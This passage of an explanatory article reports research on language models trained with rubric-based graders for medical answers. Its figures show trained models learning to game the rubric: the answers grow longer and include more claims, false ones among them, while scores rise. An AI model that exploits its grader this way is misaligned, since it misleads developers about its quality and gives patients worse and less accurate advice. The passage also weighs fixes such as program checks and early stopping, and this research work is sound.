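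Accurate grading didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without a rubric gave these changes:

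| Quality | Change after rubric training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward a response for including things. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2 percent of the weight in the rubrics the researchers examined, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose by 14.9 percentage points, and the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell by 2.0 points. At those weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the score and the second removes only about 0.2.

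The trained model's answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's physicians wrote more balanced criteria, with 22.5 percent of the weight on things answers should avoid, but the researchers saw a similar pattern with those criteria.

The finding that the answers got worse rests on model judges and only one training run per setting. A shared bias toward long answers can't explain it, since the judges favored the shorter ones. Still, physicians' ratings would be stronger evidence, particularly about factual correctness.

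This is closer to the formulaic school essay than to a shift toward typical text. When a model has learned to include every fact, disclaimer and heading that a rubric might reward, it writes answers that few people would write. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers also became more alike.

### Proposed repairs

Developers can reduce grading mistakes by leaving less to a model judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program checks the criteria it can, such as whether a response gives a particular time, and the judge grades only those that require an understanding of language. Program checks should help with criteria that name an exact answer, but they can't determine whether an explanation is clear.

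Another option is to stop training before the model learns to exploit the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less probable those answers are when it sees only the question. This gap narrows while the model is learning to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In their four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. With the weaker grader, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no such warning.

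Neither repair adds the penalties that a rubric lacks. More criteria about what to avoid could supply them, but it's hard to list every way an answer could go wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict the mistakes that mattered. Rubrics based on a model's actual failures might do better, but the developer would have to keep updating them as the model changed.

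OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length, which makes up for one missing penalty. But if developers also train on the adjusted score, the length penalty could make their models overconfident, as one did with the small Llama model. In answers about health, a model might first cut the cautions that a patient needs.
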